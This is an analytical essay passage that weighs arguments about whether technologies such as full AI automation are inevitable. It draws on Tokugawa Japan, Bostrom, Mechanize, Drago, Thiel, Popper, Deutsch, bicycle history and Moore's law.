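He chose Japan, where firearms arrived in 1543 after a storm drove a ship carrying Portuguese traders to the island of Tanegashima. According to *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, a text from Japan's transport and tourism ministry, the island's lord bought two matchlock muskets and had a swordsmith copy them. Guns then played an important part in the civil wars that ended with the founding of the Tokugawa shogunate, the military government that ruled from 1603 to 1868.

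In Dafoe's telling, the shogunate "uninvented" the gun. It gathered everyone who could make firearms in one place and paid them not to, until the country had forgotten how. The samurai stayed at the top of society, and Japan wanted little to do with foreigners. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived to open the country to trade, with steamships that could move upwind without sails. He demonstrated his cannon and handed over white flags so the Japanese could signal when they wanted a bombardment to stop. When asked whether he would bring his ships when he returned the next year, he said he would bring more. Fifteen years of upheaval ended in the Meiji Restoration of 1868, whose leaders sent people abroad to learn everything they could about Western industry. Dafoe concludes that Japan's choice lasted only until the West forced a different one on it.

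The part about guns is too simple. As Enomoto notes, most English-language writing on the subject draws heavily on *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) by Noel Perrin, a professor of English. But the historian David Howell finds in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009) that guns were surprisingly common in Tokugawa villages. For much of the period, people regarded them as farm tools for scaring or killing animals that damaged crops, and didn't use them in quarrels with one another. As people grew anxious about masterless samurai and other disorderly groups from the 1840s, before Perry came, they again saw guns unequivocally as weapons. The shogunate tightly restricted the making and owning of guns, but MLIT records that gunsmiths continued to supply it.

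To explain why a weapon as useful as the gun faded from military life, Perrin stressed the pride and tastes of the samurai. The blog post *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)* defends part of this explanation, since a warrior caste had good reason to hate a weapon that let poor men kill its members. The post also quotes a more practical explanation, that once the regional lords couldn't obtain firearms, the government had little need to produce them either.

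That explanation weakens Japan as an example of a society renouncing a technology against its own interest, but it fits Dafoe's theory fairly well. The shogunate had beaten its rivals at home and the sea kept out foreign ones, so nobody had to keep improving guns. Dafoe's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that a country on the Asian steppe would never have had that freedom. By 1853 the decisive gap was in steamships and heavy artillery, which Japan would have lacked even with plenty of muskets.

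Competition also resumed inside Japan, where the change of regime brought the first large-scale conflict in two centuries. In *Technology, Military Reform, and Warfare in the Tokugawa-Meiji Transition*, Howell (2024) treats new weapons and reorganised armies as more than a by-product of the political upheaval.

China under the Qing dynasty faced much the same foreign pressure as Japan but failed to modernise its state. Haym and Motin (2025), in *Best Practices and Elite Belief*, look for an explanation in the beliefs of the two countries' elites. "Adopt or lose" covers both outcomes, so it can't predict which one a particular country will have. The theory is stronger for the world as a whole, because the technology spreads either way. But it also depends on pressure from outside the group, such as Perry's on Japan, and humanity as a whole has no outsider to apply it. Members of a worldwide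 agreement might cheat, which is a serious problem but a different one from a fleet sent by a country that never joined.

Even on Dafoe's account, Japan followed a different course for over two hundred years. About eight generations lived and died in that time, though the period looks brief on a long enough timescale.

### The completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) gives a careful version of the claim about destinations, which he calls the *technological completion conjecture*. According to this conjecture, humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology" as long as scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease".

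The argument holds even if no one aims at a particular capability. Researchers who neglect it may still stumble on an indirect route to it, or general advances in instruments and understanding may make it so easy to develop that a tiny effort is enough. Bostrom compares research to pouring sand into a large box. Where people pour determines where the sand piles up first, but if they keep pouring, it eventually fills the whole box.

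He insists that the conjecture could be false in either of two ways. Some capability might be physically possible but so difficult that people could never achieve it, however much they worked. Or people might be able to develop something but never do so, even though research in general continues.

The condition about effort protects the conjecture less than it may seem to, because it concerns technological effort as a whole, not effort on the technology in question. A world that permanently gave up one dangerous line of research while pursuing everything else would not have "effectively ceased" its efforts, so it would refute the conjecture. The conjecture therefore holds only if every selective ban on an important capability eventually fails. Bostrom expects this because the work keeps getting easier. That is a good reason to expect a ban to need more and more enforcement, but enforcement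 might keep up. Whether it does is a political question, which the sand analogy doesn't settle.

Efforts to develop technology could also stop altogether. Extinction would end them, and so might a lasting plateau, which Bostrom says could result from a very stable political system that had greatly increased powers of surveillance and decided to preserve the status quo. Most people who want to stop one technology would consider either outcome a terrible way to do it.

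Bostrom's conjecture leaves much more open than most claims that a technology is inevitable. It doesn't imply that people will use a capability once they obtain it, and it sets no dates. Bostrom allows that the order in which technologies arrive may affect the outcome. He even accepts that if history were re-run, there might be no Industrial Revolution, only a slow trickle of invention.

### The argument that full automation is inevitable

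A much bolder version comes from the founders of Mechanize, a startup that wants to automate the whole economy. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People may put barriers in its way, but it reaches the valley floor in the end. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Every technology depends on earlier ones. Nobody could build a telescope before learning to grind lenses, so the order in which technologies become possible is not up to us.
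2. Once the prerequisites exist, invention follows quickly.
3. There is often only one efficient way to solve a problem, so different societies arrive at similar technologies.
4. If a technology offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages, and nothing else can replace it, efforts to prevent it will fail. They may delay it.
5. AI that replaces human workers entirely will offer such advantages over AI that only assists them.
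6. So somebody will build AI that replaces all human labour, and the only real choice is whether to hasten it or wait for others.

They support the second and third premises with evidence from simultaneous inventions and isolated civilisations, and add a recent example. Based on Nvidia's revenue, they estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. Dafoe makes a similar point about neural networks. The basic ideas existed long before anyone could afford to run them at scale, and once computing is cheap enough for any doctoral student to experiment, somebody is likely to find whatever is still missing. Cost therefore limits how early a breakthrough can happen more firmly than how late.

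Barnett and colleagues illustrate the fifth premise with the example of cleaning rooms. If cleaners get better vacuums or robotic arms, every room still needs a person in it, whereas a thousand robots that do the whole job can clean a thousand rooms with no people. Barnett and colleagues expect the same logic to apply to virtually every job.

The argument depends most on its fourth premise, that bans on a sufficiently advantageous technology fail. Catholic monarchies tried to control the printing press through licensing and censorship. Britain prohibited the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption, but gave up within about five years as the software spread over the internet. These efforts failed, but in each case the technology already existed and worked. They show how hard it is to keep an invention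 from spreading, but are weaker evidence about whether people can refrain from making it. Nuclear weapons are a closer case, although every country after the first knew they could be built.

The conclusion is also stronger than the premises support. Barnett and colleagues write that AIs which replace workers "will likely be far more competitive, making their creation inevitable", but a premise that is only likely can't show that the outcome is inevitable. If an argument needs four independent premises and each has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is about 66%.

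The claim that humanity will develop technologies in roughly the same order whatever it does has a further problem. Barnett and colleagues sensibly concede that bans and regulation can cause delay. But if people can delay one technology and leave another alone, they can change which comes first. Only the eventual outcome is then fixed, along with the order of technologies where one is a prerequisite for another. Lenses must come before telescopes, but no such dependency determines whether a new weapon arrives before or after the defence against it.

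### Does the claim shrink, and could anything refute it?

Luke Drago, co-founder of a company that builds AI to assist individual people, attacks the argument from several sides. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, names it after the theologian John Calvin, who taught that God decides before people are born which of them he will save. (Drago's firm, Workshop Labs, competes with Mechanize's vision, so neither side is disinterested.)

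One of his charges is that the claim narrows halfway through. At first, technologies in general emerge almost spontaneously when conditions are right, but once nuclear power and human cloning come up, only technologies with decisive advantages are inevitable. A determinist can reply that these claims are compatible, because most inventions tend to appear when they become feasible, and the tendency becomes something like a law when the advantage is overwhelming. This is a reasonable position, but it leaves the argument with less evidence. Two inventors of the telephone reached the patent office on the same day, but nobody was trying to stop them, so their case can't show what happens when a determined coalition opposes a technology.

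Drago also says that nothing could refute the claim. If a society leaves a technology undeveloped, the determinist can say that it wasn't decisively important or that not enough time has passed. Barnett and colleagues reason a little like this about cloning. They set it aside because its benefits would take many decades to appear and only one generation has gone by.

A determinist could repair this defect. People can often estimate a technology's advantage before anyone builds it. Physicists had a good idea what an atomic bomb would do before 1945, and economists can estimate the value of automating a job. A determinist could therefore list the feasible but unbuilt technologies that promise the largest gains, say how large a gain counts as overwhelming, and set a date by which someone will have built them. The threshold and the date would make the prediction testable, since nothing that happens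 could contradict "it will come eventually."

Barnett and colleagues say that nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal, gas and other sources could replace it. Drago's best point is that fossil fuels themselves lacked a competitive substitute for a long time. Solar and wind power eventually became competitive because governments and investors funded them through years of losses. So whether a technology is irreplaceable can depend on what people funded twenty years earlier.

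He hopes to do the same for AI that assists workers, but that is much less certain, and he says he can't guarantee it. Part of his case was that AI agents still struggled in 2025, but by late 2026 they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A determinist can also point out that solar panels only had to produce the same electricity at a competitive price, whereas an assisted worker has to keep competing with a machine that needs no worker and continues to improve.

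Dafoe also has more general doubts about steering technology. To redirect it, somebody has to identify two viable paths and foresee where each leads. Identifying two is hard because the market already pays well for knowing even one. These doubts apply most strongly to grand redirections. He gives the seatbelt as a simple case that avoids them, since people could have developed it before the car.

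### Can humanity get better at coordinating?

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, thinks the argument assumes that humanity's present lack of coordination is permanent. Humanity's capacity to act like a single agent is limited now but can grow, and a civilisation that could act on its intentions would be able to choose which possible technologies to develop. Dafoe's remarks partly support this. He says that military competition has declined a great deal in the modern era, that there is more of a global culture than there was a century ago, and that this can change the pressure from above.

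One reply is that institutions grow slowly. If they need a century or more to become strong enough, and companies need a decade or two to automate most work, institutions will be too late. This reply is strong for AI but weaker for technologies that are further off.

Delay and coordination can also reinforce each other. Suppose a ban has a 5% chance of breaking down each year. Half of such bans fail within fourteen years and all of them fail eventually, which is what people mean when they say that a ban "only delays the inevitable". But if inspectors and treaties improve, so that the chance shrinks by a tenth of its value every year, about 60% of the bans never fail. Bostrom makes the same mathematical point about civilisations that repeatedly collapse and recover, a cycle that is certain to end unless the chance of breaking out of it falls toward zero fast enough. Nobody knows whether the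 chance of breaking a ban on advanced AI would rise or fall over time, since cheaper computing raises it and better verification lowers it.

### Why recruit for the inevitable?

Barnett and colleagues end their essay by asking whether readers want to help "accelerate the inevitable", and mention that they are hiring software engineers. Drago finds this revealing, and argues that people who really believed an outcome was inevitable wouldn't need to work for it. Yet Marx called the revolution a law of history and wrote a pamphlet to bring it about, and Calvin preached tirelessly to people whose fate he thought God had already settled.

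Put that way, the objection repeats the idle argument. An outcome can be inevitable because people will work for it, as Cohen said of Marx's revolution, and recruiting them is then part of how it comes about. Someone who wants a share of the profits may also join a project that would succeed without them. Barnett and colleagues have another answer. They think full automation will bring medical cures that could extend billions of lives, so it matters how soon it comes.

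That answer is good, but opponents can use it too. If speeding up a technology by a year is worth a career to someone who expects cures, delaying it by a year can be worth a career to someone who expects a catastrophe. Roughly 60 million people die each year, so a technology that prevented half of those deaths would save 30 million lives by arriving a year earlier. If a year's delay let researchers reduce the risk of human extinction by one percentage point, it would save 80 million lives on average, given a world population of about eight billion. Both figures are only illustrations. People who disagree about which is closer to the truth are disagreeing about the technology's benefits and risks, not about whether it is inevitable.

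Drago adds that companies recruit so eagerly because few people can advance the most capable AI systems. He cites a researcher who turned down a billion dollars from Meta, which reportedly had to raise its offer to $1.5 billion. People this scarce can probably affect the pace of AI progress, at least for a while, by refusing offers as well as by accepting them.

### Does "it will happen anyway" excuse anyone?

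Drago compares "the incentives made me do it" with the soldier's excuse that he was only following orders. Barnett and colleagues don't use the argument as an excuse, because they think full automation is desirable, but others do.

Suppose a burglar wants a safe opened in a town with ten dishonest locksmiths. Whoever opens it can truthfully say that one of the others would have done it instead. If that were enough to excuse him, it would excuse any of the ten, and nobody would be responsible even though one of them opened the safe. Being replaceable affects how much good a locksmith would do by refusing, but taking part is still his choice.

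Replaceability still matters a lot to people who judge actions only by their results. An engineer might reasonably join a project they dislike if the likely replacement would be more careless. But this argument requires that the replacement would produce much the same thing at much the same time. Claims about where technology will eventually end up help least here, because they only concern whether the thing will exist someday.

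*Water Above the Ocean* makes this case from a determinist position, holding that technology largely shapes societies. It borrows the image of the stream to point out that much of the world's water is not at the bottom of the sea, and some of it has been ice for over a million years. It also compares how countries left the British Empire. The essay treats the empire's breakup as inevitable, but Canada and Australia separated slowly and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. Even if the breakup was certain, anyone who could have influenced how it happened bore a great deal of responsibility.

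Much about automation is open in the same way. Drago quotes an earlier estimate by Barnett of a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence level within 20 years. In a later essay that Drago also quotes, Mechanize expects investments, welfare payments and charity to support people who can no longer live on wages. If so, it matters a great deal whether those arrangements exist before the wages disappear, and a company that speeds up automation leaves less time to set them up. Mechanize can argue that the speed is worth it, but not while also arguing that its work makes no difference, because then the engineers it hopes to hire wouldn't speed anything up.

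## The case that the future must be deliberately built

Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and has invested in technology companies ever since, thinks that it matters a great deal whether particular people work on a technology. It would hardly matter if competition decided which technologies arrive. He explained his view to the economist Tyler Cowen in early 2015, in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Peter Thiel on Stagnation, Innovation, and What Not To Name Your Company*.

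Cowen popularised the term "great stagnation" for the slowdown in progress since about the 1970s, which Thiel sees almost everywhere outside computing. Cowen asked Thiel what number someone could watch during a long nap to know that the stagnation was over. Thiel rejected the question: "I don't think the future is this fixed thing that just exists." He said that whether the stagnation ends depends on people, and that it never will if everybody takes a nap. He disagreed with the accelerating charts in Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* partly because he was more pessimistic, but he also disliked a vision in which "all you have to do is sit back, eat popcorn, and watch" the future unfold like a film.

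The popcorn objection doesn't depend on the pessimism. Someone could think technology is advancing fast and still believe progress would stop without effort, so the objection would stand even if all of Kurzweil's curves were accurate. In a collection of his remarks that Ngo and Nixon compiled, Thiel compares Kurzweil's vision with Hollywood films in which robots kill everyone, and both take the acceleration for granted.

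His criticism of Cowen was a little harsh, though, because an economist can look for a sign that stagnation has ended without believing that it will end by itself.

### Four attitudes to the future

Thiel's book *Zero to One* (2014) grew out of a course he taught at Stanford. *Peter Thiel's CS183*, a set of notes by his student Blake Masters, covers the class on attitudes to the future. Thiel sorted these attitudes by whether people expect the future to be better or worse than the present, and by whether they think they can know and control it or put it down to chance. The notes use the words "determinate" and "indeterminate", which became "definite" and "indefinite" in the book.

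| Attitude | What people expect | What they mostly do | Thiel's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definite optimism | A better future that they have plans to build | Engineering and art | The United States until the 1950s or 1960s |
| Indefinite optimism | A better future, but they don't know how it will come | Law and finance | The United States from 1982 to 2007 |
| Definite pessimism | A worse future that they can prepare for | Rationing, saving and copying | China |
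| Indefinite pessimism | A worse future, and they don't know what to do about it | Insurance | Japan since the 1990s, and Europe |

One of Thiel's definite optimists is John Reber, a teacher and amateur theatre producer who wanted to rebuild San Francisco Bay in the 1940s. Reber proposed two huge dams, 20,000 acres of new land and a 32-lane highway. The plan had flaws, including freshwater lakes that would have evaporated too quickly, but Congress held hearings on it. Thiel thinks people today would dismiss such a plan as lunacy without examining it.

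Thiel illustrates indefinite optimism by tracing what happens to the money after a founder sells a company. The founder doesn't know what to do with it, so he gives it to a bank. The bank doesn't know either, so it spreads the money among institutional investors, who spread it among many companies' shares. The companies try to generate cash, which goes back to the investors. All of them expect to gain, but nobody has an idea of what to build. Thiel asks how people can be so optimistic about "a future that no one is working toward".

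A defender of finance could answer that investors don't need plans if the companies they own have them. An investor who buys a little of every company can fund engines and drugs without knowing anything about either. Thiel's cycle is a problem only if the companies have also run out of ideas. Thiel thought many had, because American companies were then hoarding about a trillion dollars of cash a year. He also concedes that unplanned trial and error can produce steady improvement, as evolution does, but points out that evolution takes billions of years to work reasonably well.

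The scheme describes attitudes better than it explains how countries behave. Thiel attributes China's savings rate of nearly 40% to pessimism, for example, but families may also save heavily because they lack good public pensions.

Kurzweil doesn't fit neatly into any of the four groups, because Thiel's "definite" combines knowing the future with controlling it. Kurzweil believes he can predict the broad future and when it will arrive, but he doesn't think anyone in particular controls it. If definite optimists expect a better future because they have a plan to build it, a reader who merely trusts Kurzweil's curves is an indefinite optimist, even with dates for what will happen. Thiel's classifications are not entirely consistent on this point. His class put Marx among the definite optimists because of five-year plans, yet Marx also thought he knew where history was going.

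### How failure can keep a field empty

In his conversation with Cowen, Thiel gave regulation as one of two reasons why progress in computing had outpaced progress in transport, energy and medicine. Starting a software company cost perhaps $100,000, he said, whereas getting a new drug past the American regulator cost about $1 billion.

Thiel's other reason was *hysteresis*, meaning that a system's state depends on its history, so an effect can outlast its cause. Talented people avoid fields with a record of failure, and without them those fields fail again. Thiel said that no "halfway sane parent" would encourage a child to study nuclear engineering. Success in software, by contrast, keeps attracting people who produce more success.

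Suppose a field needs 1,000 engineers to produce one notable success per decade, and students join only if they have seen a success in the past ten years. With 1,200 engineers, the field can carry on indefinitely. But if a harsh new rule drives out 400 of them, the remaining 800 produce no successes and recruit nobody. The field then empties as they retire, even if the government repeals the rule in the meantime and the technology is as promising as before. Thiel's remedy is to create a few conspicuous successes, which could set a precedent and attract recruits who go on to produce more.

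But failure is also informative. People may leave a field because the technology doesn't work or costs too much, and then their leaving saves everyone time. Thiel accepts that some abandoned ideas, perhaps including jet packs, are bad. An observer who sees only an empty field can't tell whether people avoid it because of its reputation or because of physical limits.

Clean energy shows how hard it is to judge a technology's prospects. In 2011 Thiel wrote that "clean tech" had become a toxic term in Silicon Valley, and he feared that cheap, dirty coal would replace expensive oil. Solar and wind power later became competitive, largely because governments and other investors did not share Silicon Valley's opinion and kept funding them. Silicon Valley had read too much into the early failures, as Thiel's theory would predict, and Thiel had made the same mistake.

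Students also respond to success less reliably than the theory suggests. Thiel told Cowen that petroleum engineering had not attracted many more people despite a decade-long boom. An empty field also appeals to founders because it has no competitors. Thiel advises founders to look for such fields, and anyone who follows his advice helps to end the neglect he describes.

### A technology nobody works on

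Thiel's reply to Cowen rests on a short argument:

1. Technologies get built only if people work on them.
2. Whether people work on a particular technology depends on decisions, such as what to study, fund or permit.
3. So if everyone decides to leave a technology alone, nobody ever builds it.

The first premise is true only if "work" includes work with some other aim. The physicists who discovered radioactivity in the 1890s weren't trying to build power stations, and Bostrom's completion conjecture relies partly on such indirect routes. But someone who discovers a useful effect by accident still has to decide to develop it, and building a nuclear reactor takes many people years of deliberate work. Even if machines take over much of the research, somebody has to decide to run them.

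The second premise doesn't imply that the decisions are hard to predict, so Kurzweil and other determinists can accept it too.

The conclusion is therefore close to a truism, like saying there will be no bread if nobody bakes. To use the argument against Kurzweil, Thiel needs the stronger claim that people will in fact leave some valuable technologies undeveloped for a very long time unless somebody makes a special effort.

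He doesn't believe this of all technologies, or even of most work. In Ngo and Nixon's collection, he complains that most charities support causes so conventional that if they stopped, "there'd be 100 other people doing it". He advises people to look for work that nobody else in the world would do. This advice is useful only if some work, but not all, would get done by someone else anyway. He and the determinists disagree about how many valuable technologies nobody else would build, which depends on how many groups could build each one and how long they have to try.

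### Popper against prophets and planners

Popper argued that nobody can predict future discoveries. His argument is a reason to think the future is open, and it doesn't depend on anyone's motivation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he supported it by arguing that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can use scientific methods to predict its own future results.

The best objection to using Popper's argument against Kurzweil is that the rate of discovery may still be predictable. Its strength depends on how many discoveries a trend needs. If computing gets cheaper through about 400 small improvements a year that arrive independently, the yearly number will usually stay within 10% of 400. But if a technology depends on breakthroughs that arrive once a decade on average, there is a 37% chance that a whole decade will pass without one. Popper's argument is therefore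 much weaker against Kurzweil's price curves than against his dates for technologies that need a few large ideas.

Even a steady rate depends on conditions, and Popper, quoted by Farnam Street, complained that a believer in historical laws "cannot imagine a change in the conditions of change". Mises Wire, a libertarian economics site, mentions the defense that Marx described tendencies and never called them inevitable. Kurzweil could say the same about his curves, but he would then have to say what might end them.

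Popper supports Thiel only in part, because he used the same argument against grand plans. Anyone who designs a whole society for the next fifty years is planning for knowledge that doesn't exist yet. Popper preferred what he called *piecemeal social engineering*, in which reformers pursue one goal at a time, watch for side effects and correct their mistakes. Thiel's class, by contrast, admired Robert Moses, the official who rebuilt much of New York over several decades. At one point Moses held twelve senior posts, and he bulldozed neighbourhoods to make way for parks and roads.

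Popper's objection is strong against plans like that, because no planner can foresee how a city's millions of people will react. It is much weaker against a project such as the Moon landing, which had a single goal and relied mostly on known physics. The engineers could test each part and change it when it failed. A plan can specify what to build and still leave room for correction, as most of the plans Thiel recommends to founders do.

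### Prediction and prophecy

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and pioneer of quantum computing, built on Popper's argument. He distinguishes *prediction*, which follows from a good explanation, from *prophecy*, which is a claim to know what nobody can know yet.

In an interview with Walker in *Against Bayesianism*, Deutsch gives the example of someone in 1900 trying to forecast the energy supply. Scientists had only recently discovered radioactivity and didn't know that it could produce useful energy, so the forecaster would have left out nuclear power. Even if they had magically learned that it was coming, they might have wrongly predicted that it would replace fossil fuels by the middle of the century and that global warming would never happen, because they couldn't have foreseen an environmental movement that opposed nuclear power. A forecaster would therefore need to know what people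 will think of future inventions as well as what those inventions will be.

Deutsch's example of good reasoning comes from Jules Verne's novel *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Seas*, written when nobody knew whether there was land at the South Pole. Verne argued that icebergs come from glaciers, that glaciers form on land, and that the southern seas are full of icebergs, so there must be a continent there. He asked what would have to exist to produce the icebergs, rather than extending a pattern.

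The distinction is hard to keep to, even for Deutsch. Walker reminded him that he had written in *The Beginning of Infinity* about humans achieving immortality within the next few lifetimes. Deutsch couldn't remember the wording, but said that if he had written that people will solve the problem within a given time, it was a prophecy and he shouldn't have put it that way.

His strictest statement of the rule goes too far. He claims, in a passage Zender quotes from the book, that no good explanation can predict the outcome, "or the probability of an outcome", of anything that new knowledge will significantly affect. Medical knowledge affects how long people live, yet insurers estimate next year's deaths very well. According to figures from Thiel's class, a college student has about a one in 1,000 chance of dying in a given year, and a 100-year-old about one in two. Such estimates work because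 medicine seldom changes much in a year. They are less reliable over fifty years, and they don't show what researchers could achieve if they tried. Thiel complains that people treat the estimates as a limit and stop looking for cures.

Deutsch makes a similar argument about Mars. Astronomers can predict its orbit, even though people might one day move the planet, because moving it would take an extreme change in what humans can do. So a forecaster can also use a good explanation to judge how much new knowledge would upset the forecast.

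Kurzweil explains his curves by arguing that better tools help people build still better tools. Deutsch holds that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that changing any part would stop it from accounting for the facts. Kurzweil's explanation doesn't do well by this standard, because diminishing returns combined with steadily rising spending would produce the same straight line.

Deutsch is nevertheless an optimist. In Horgan's *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, he defines optimism as the view that "all evils are due to a lack of knowledge" and that reason and science can supply that knowledge. This is a claim about what people can achieve, so it could be true even if the next century went badly.

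He told Walker that progress has slowed in many fields because of specific mistakes in universities and government, which people could reverse by changing their attitude. He rejects the idea that scientists have already made the easy discoveries. In physics, he says, there is more low-hanging fruit than ever, but "picking it is stigmatised". His argument resembles Thiel's account of empty fields and has the same weakness, since there is no way to count discoveries that haven't been made.

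### How the bicycle got its shape

The social constructivists who made technological determinism unfashionable offered case studies instead of arguments about knowledge, and the best-known case is the bicycle. In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), the sociologists Pinch and Bijker borrowed a rule from the sociology of science that true and false beliefs should be explained in the same way. Under this rule, a sociologist should look for the same kinds of causes behind physicists' belief in X-rays, which exist, and in N-rays, which don't. For machines, this means that a historian can't explain a design's success simply by saying that it worked, because people first had to agree on what counted as working.

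*The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* describes a three-stage method for studying how society shapes technology. Researchers first show that different groups saw an object differently, then find out how the disagreement ended, and finally connect both to the wider society. *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* lists some of the groups around the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s, including manufacturers, young athletic riders, women cyclists and people who opposed cycling. The athletes saw it as a fast machine that showed off their courage, but many others thought it was dangerous because riders could easily fall on their heads.

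The air-filled tyre had a similar history. Its makers meant it to reduce vibration, which racing cyclists didn't consider a problem, and people laughed when it first appeared on a racetrack. Then riders who used it began to win. In Pinch and Bijker's account, the argument ended because people had come to see the tyre as a way to go faster rather than a way to reduce vibration.

*The Social Construction of Technology*, by the sociologists Klein and Kleinman, summarises the general claim that design work stops when the relevant groups accept that the object works for them, not when it works "in some objective sense". They call the approach "agency-centered", and their own article turns to social structure, which matters because the groups don't bargain as equals. A manufacturer could decide which bicycles went on sale, whereas a woman who wanted a safer one could mostly just decide whether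 to buy it.

The history of the bicycle also offers determinists some support. On a high-wheeler, the pedals turn the front wheel directly, so each turn moves the rider forward by one circumference, or about 4.7 metres for a wheel 1.5 metres across. That is why racers wanted huge wheels. A chain that turns a 70-centimetre wheel twice for each turn of the pedals moves the rider 4.4 metres, almost as far, with the rider's feet near the ground. Once manufacturers could make good chains, the low bicycle was better for nearly everyone, and its basic layout has lasted for well over a century. The tyre's critics stopped laughing when they saw race results, which are about as objective a test of a bicycle as there is.

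Pinch and Bijker's study of the bicycle is good evidence that people's values influence which designs they try, whom those designs suit and how long an inferior one lasts. It is much weaker evidence that people might have ended up with no bicycle at all, since every group in it was arguing about one that already existed.

### Progress through choice and effort

Jason Crawford, who founded the Roots of Progress Institute, applies the argument to progress as a whole. In *Progress studies as a moral imperative* (2019), he argues that progress is real and important but "not automatic or inevitable", so people need to understand its causes to protect and strengthen them. In the interview *How innovation reshaped human life in just a few generations*, he says that progress happens "through choice and effort" and that people must also believe it is possible and desirable.

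He thinks people have made the opposite mistake before. According to Big Think's *The moment every civilization fears*, most ages saw history as a cycle of ups and downs. This began to change around the 1500s, and the belief that progress would continue automatically spread until the First World War shattered it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress* notes that one version of that belief, in which history is bound to reach a goal of its own, leaves people little part in advancing or obstructing progress.

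Even if progress depends on choice and effort, it could still be inevitable if people were always going to make that effort. Crawford therefore needs evidence that people can fail to make it. The thousands of years in which living standards barely rose don't settle the question, because Kurzweil can answer that an exponential curve looks flat for most of its length. Comparing societies in the same period, such as Japan and China in the nineteenth century, gives better evidence. Japan industrialised far sooner, and a single worldwide curve of improving tools doesn't explain why.

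The claim that progress requires belief in it is less convincing. If people in most ages thought that history went in circles, then they domesticated crops, smelted iron and built cathedrals without believing in progress. Belief may speed progress up, especially when a project needs investors, but it can't be necessary for every kind of improvement.

Crawford's practical advice is still sound despite these objections. If there is even a modest chance that progress depends on institutions that people could damage, it is worth finding out which ones.

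### The inventor's reply

Kurzweil has a good personal defence against the charge that his forecasts encourage people to sit back and watch. He began studying trends in order to time his own inventions, and he still had to do the work of building them.

Suppose a reading machine needs a component that costs $1,000 today, and its price halves every 18 months. If the machine takes three years to develop, its designers should plan for a component that costs $250. Designers who ignore the trend will either give up on a product that would have sold or build one that is out of date by the time it goes on sale. A forecast used this way is part of a definite plan, and as an inventor, Kurzweil looks like the kind of optimist Thiel admires.

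Trends can also reveal what a planner's instincts miss. Kurzweil's curves were a better guide to AI than Thiel's instincts were. When Cowen asked which breakthrough would end the stagnation, Thiel chose self-driving cars as a natural candidate and said that AI felt "slightly overhyped".

The defence is limited because inventors, unlike surfers waiting for a wave, together create the progress they are waiting for. The designers of the reading machine can count on a $250 component only because engineers at other companies are working to make it cheaper, and those engineers are counting on others in turn. Each company can sensibly treat everyone else's work as given, but if they all just waited, nobody would do the work. Kurzweil's advice suits a single inventor deciding when to start, while Thiel is talking about what happens if everybody waits.

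### The choice not to build

If people can decide to build a technology, they can also decide not to. Thiel's examples include some successful refusals. According to the notes on his class, Moses planned a highway through Greenwich Village in 1965, and enough people protested to stop it. In Ngo and Nixon's collection, Thiel says that environmentalism and fears about nuclear weapons defeated the nuclear industry's promise of electricity too cheap to meter. He counts this as a loss, but someone who fears a technology can take it as evidence that opposition works. His theory of empty fields also suggests that the effects of opposition can last, since a field that has lost its students may stay small long after the protests end.

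Refusing to build a technology is harder than building it in one respect, because every capable group must hold back, while one determined group may be enough to build it. So someone can consistently believe that progress takes deliberate effort and that restraint is difficult. But anyone who argues that valuable technologies lie neglected for generations cannot also argue that no valuable technology can stay unbuilt.

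Thiel wants people to use their freedom to build. According to Shortform's *Technology and the Future*, he argues in *Zero to One* that without new technology, competition for resources could turn into a global conflict that ends in extinction. He warned again in Interesting Times' *A Mind-Bending Conversation with Peter Thiel* (2025) that a lack of progress could lead to catastrophe.

Deutsch also favours building faster. He told Walker that every earlier civilisation perished, and that a little more knowledge, about hygiene or irrigation for example, could have saved each one. None, he said, died from having too much scientific knowledge. This history is less reassuring than it sounds, because before the twentieth century no civilisation had enough scientific knowledge to destroy itself with it.

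## Does research effort follow the curve or make it?

Kurzweil and Thiel agree that computing has improved very fast for decades, but they disagree about how much that progress depended on the people who worked on it. Moore's law is a good test case because records of both the progress and the research behind it go back about half a century.

### How a line through five points became a schedule

In 1965 Gordon Moore ran research at Fairchild Semiconductor, a chip maker. *Moore's Law@50* (Laws, 2015) describes how he tried to persuade customers to use the newest chips in their computers. Moore plotted the number of components that Fairchild could fit on a chip at the lowest cost per component, and drew a line through just five points. He extended the line ten years, with the number doubling every year, and reached about 65,000 components in 1975.

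Others in the industry also made forecasts. Kevin Kelly's *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?* (The Technium, 2009) quotes Moore's memory of a 1964 conference where three executives looked about ten years ahead. Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments expected the industry to make 750 million logic gates a year. Harry Knowles of Westinghouse expected 250,000 gates on a single wafer, the silicon disc that manufacturers cut into chips. Lester Hogan of Motorola expected a finished wafer to cost $10. Moore noticed that if all three were right, the industry would need only 3,000 wafers a year, costing $30,000 in total. Haggerty was the furthest off, because people wanted vastly more gates once they were cheap. Sales to meet that demand later paid for much of the research.

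By 1975 Moore had co-founded Intel, and his forecast had come true. He looked at newer products, such as memory chips and microprocessors, and changed the expected doubling time to two years.

Carver Mead, an electrical engineer at Caltech, gave Moore's law its name and a basis in physics. Moore had asked him in 1967 how small transistors could get. Mead calculated that shrinking a transistor improves almost everything about it at once, including its speed, power use and cost. He toured companies and military laboratories with Moore's latest plots to convince people that transistors could be made smaller.

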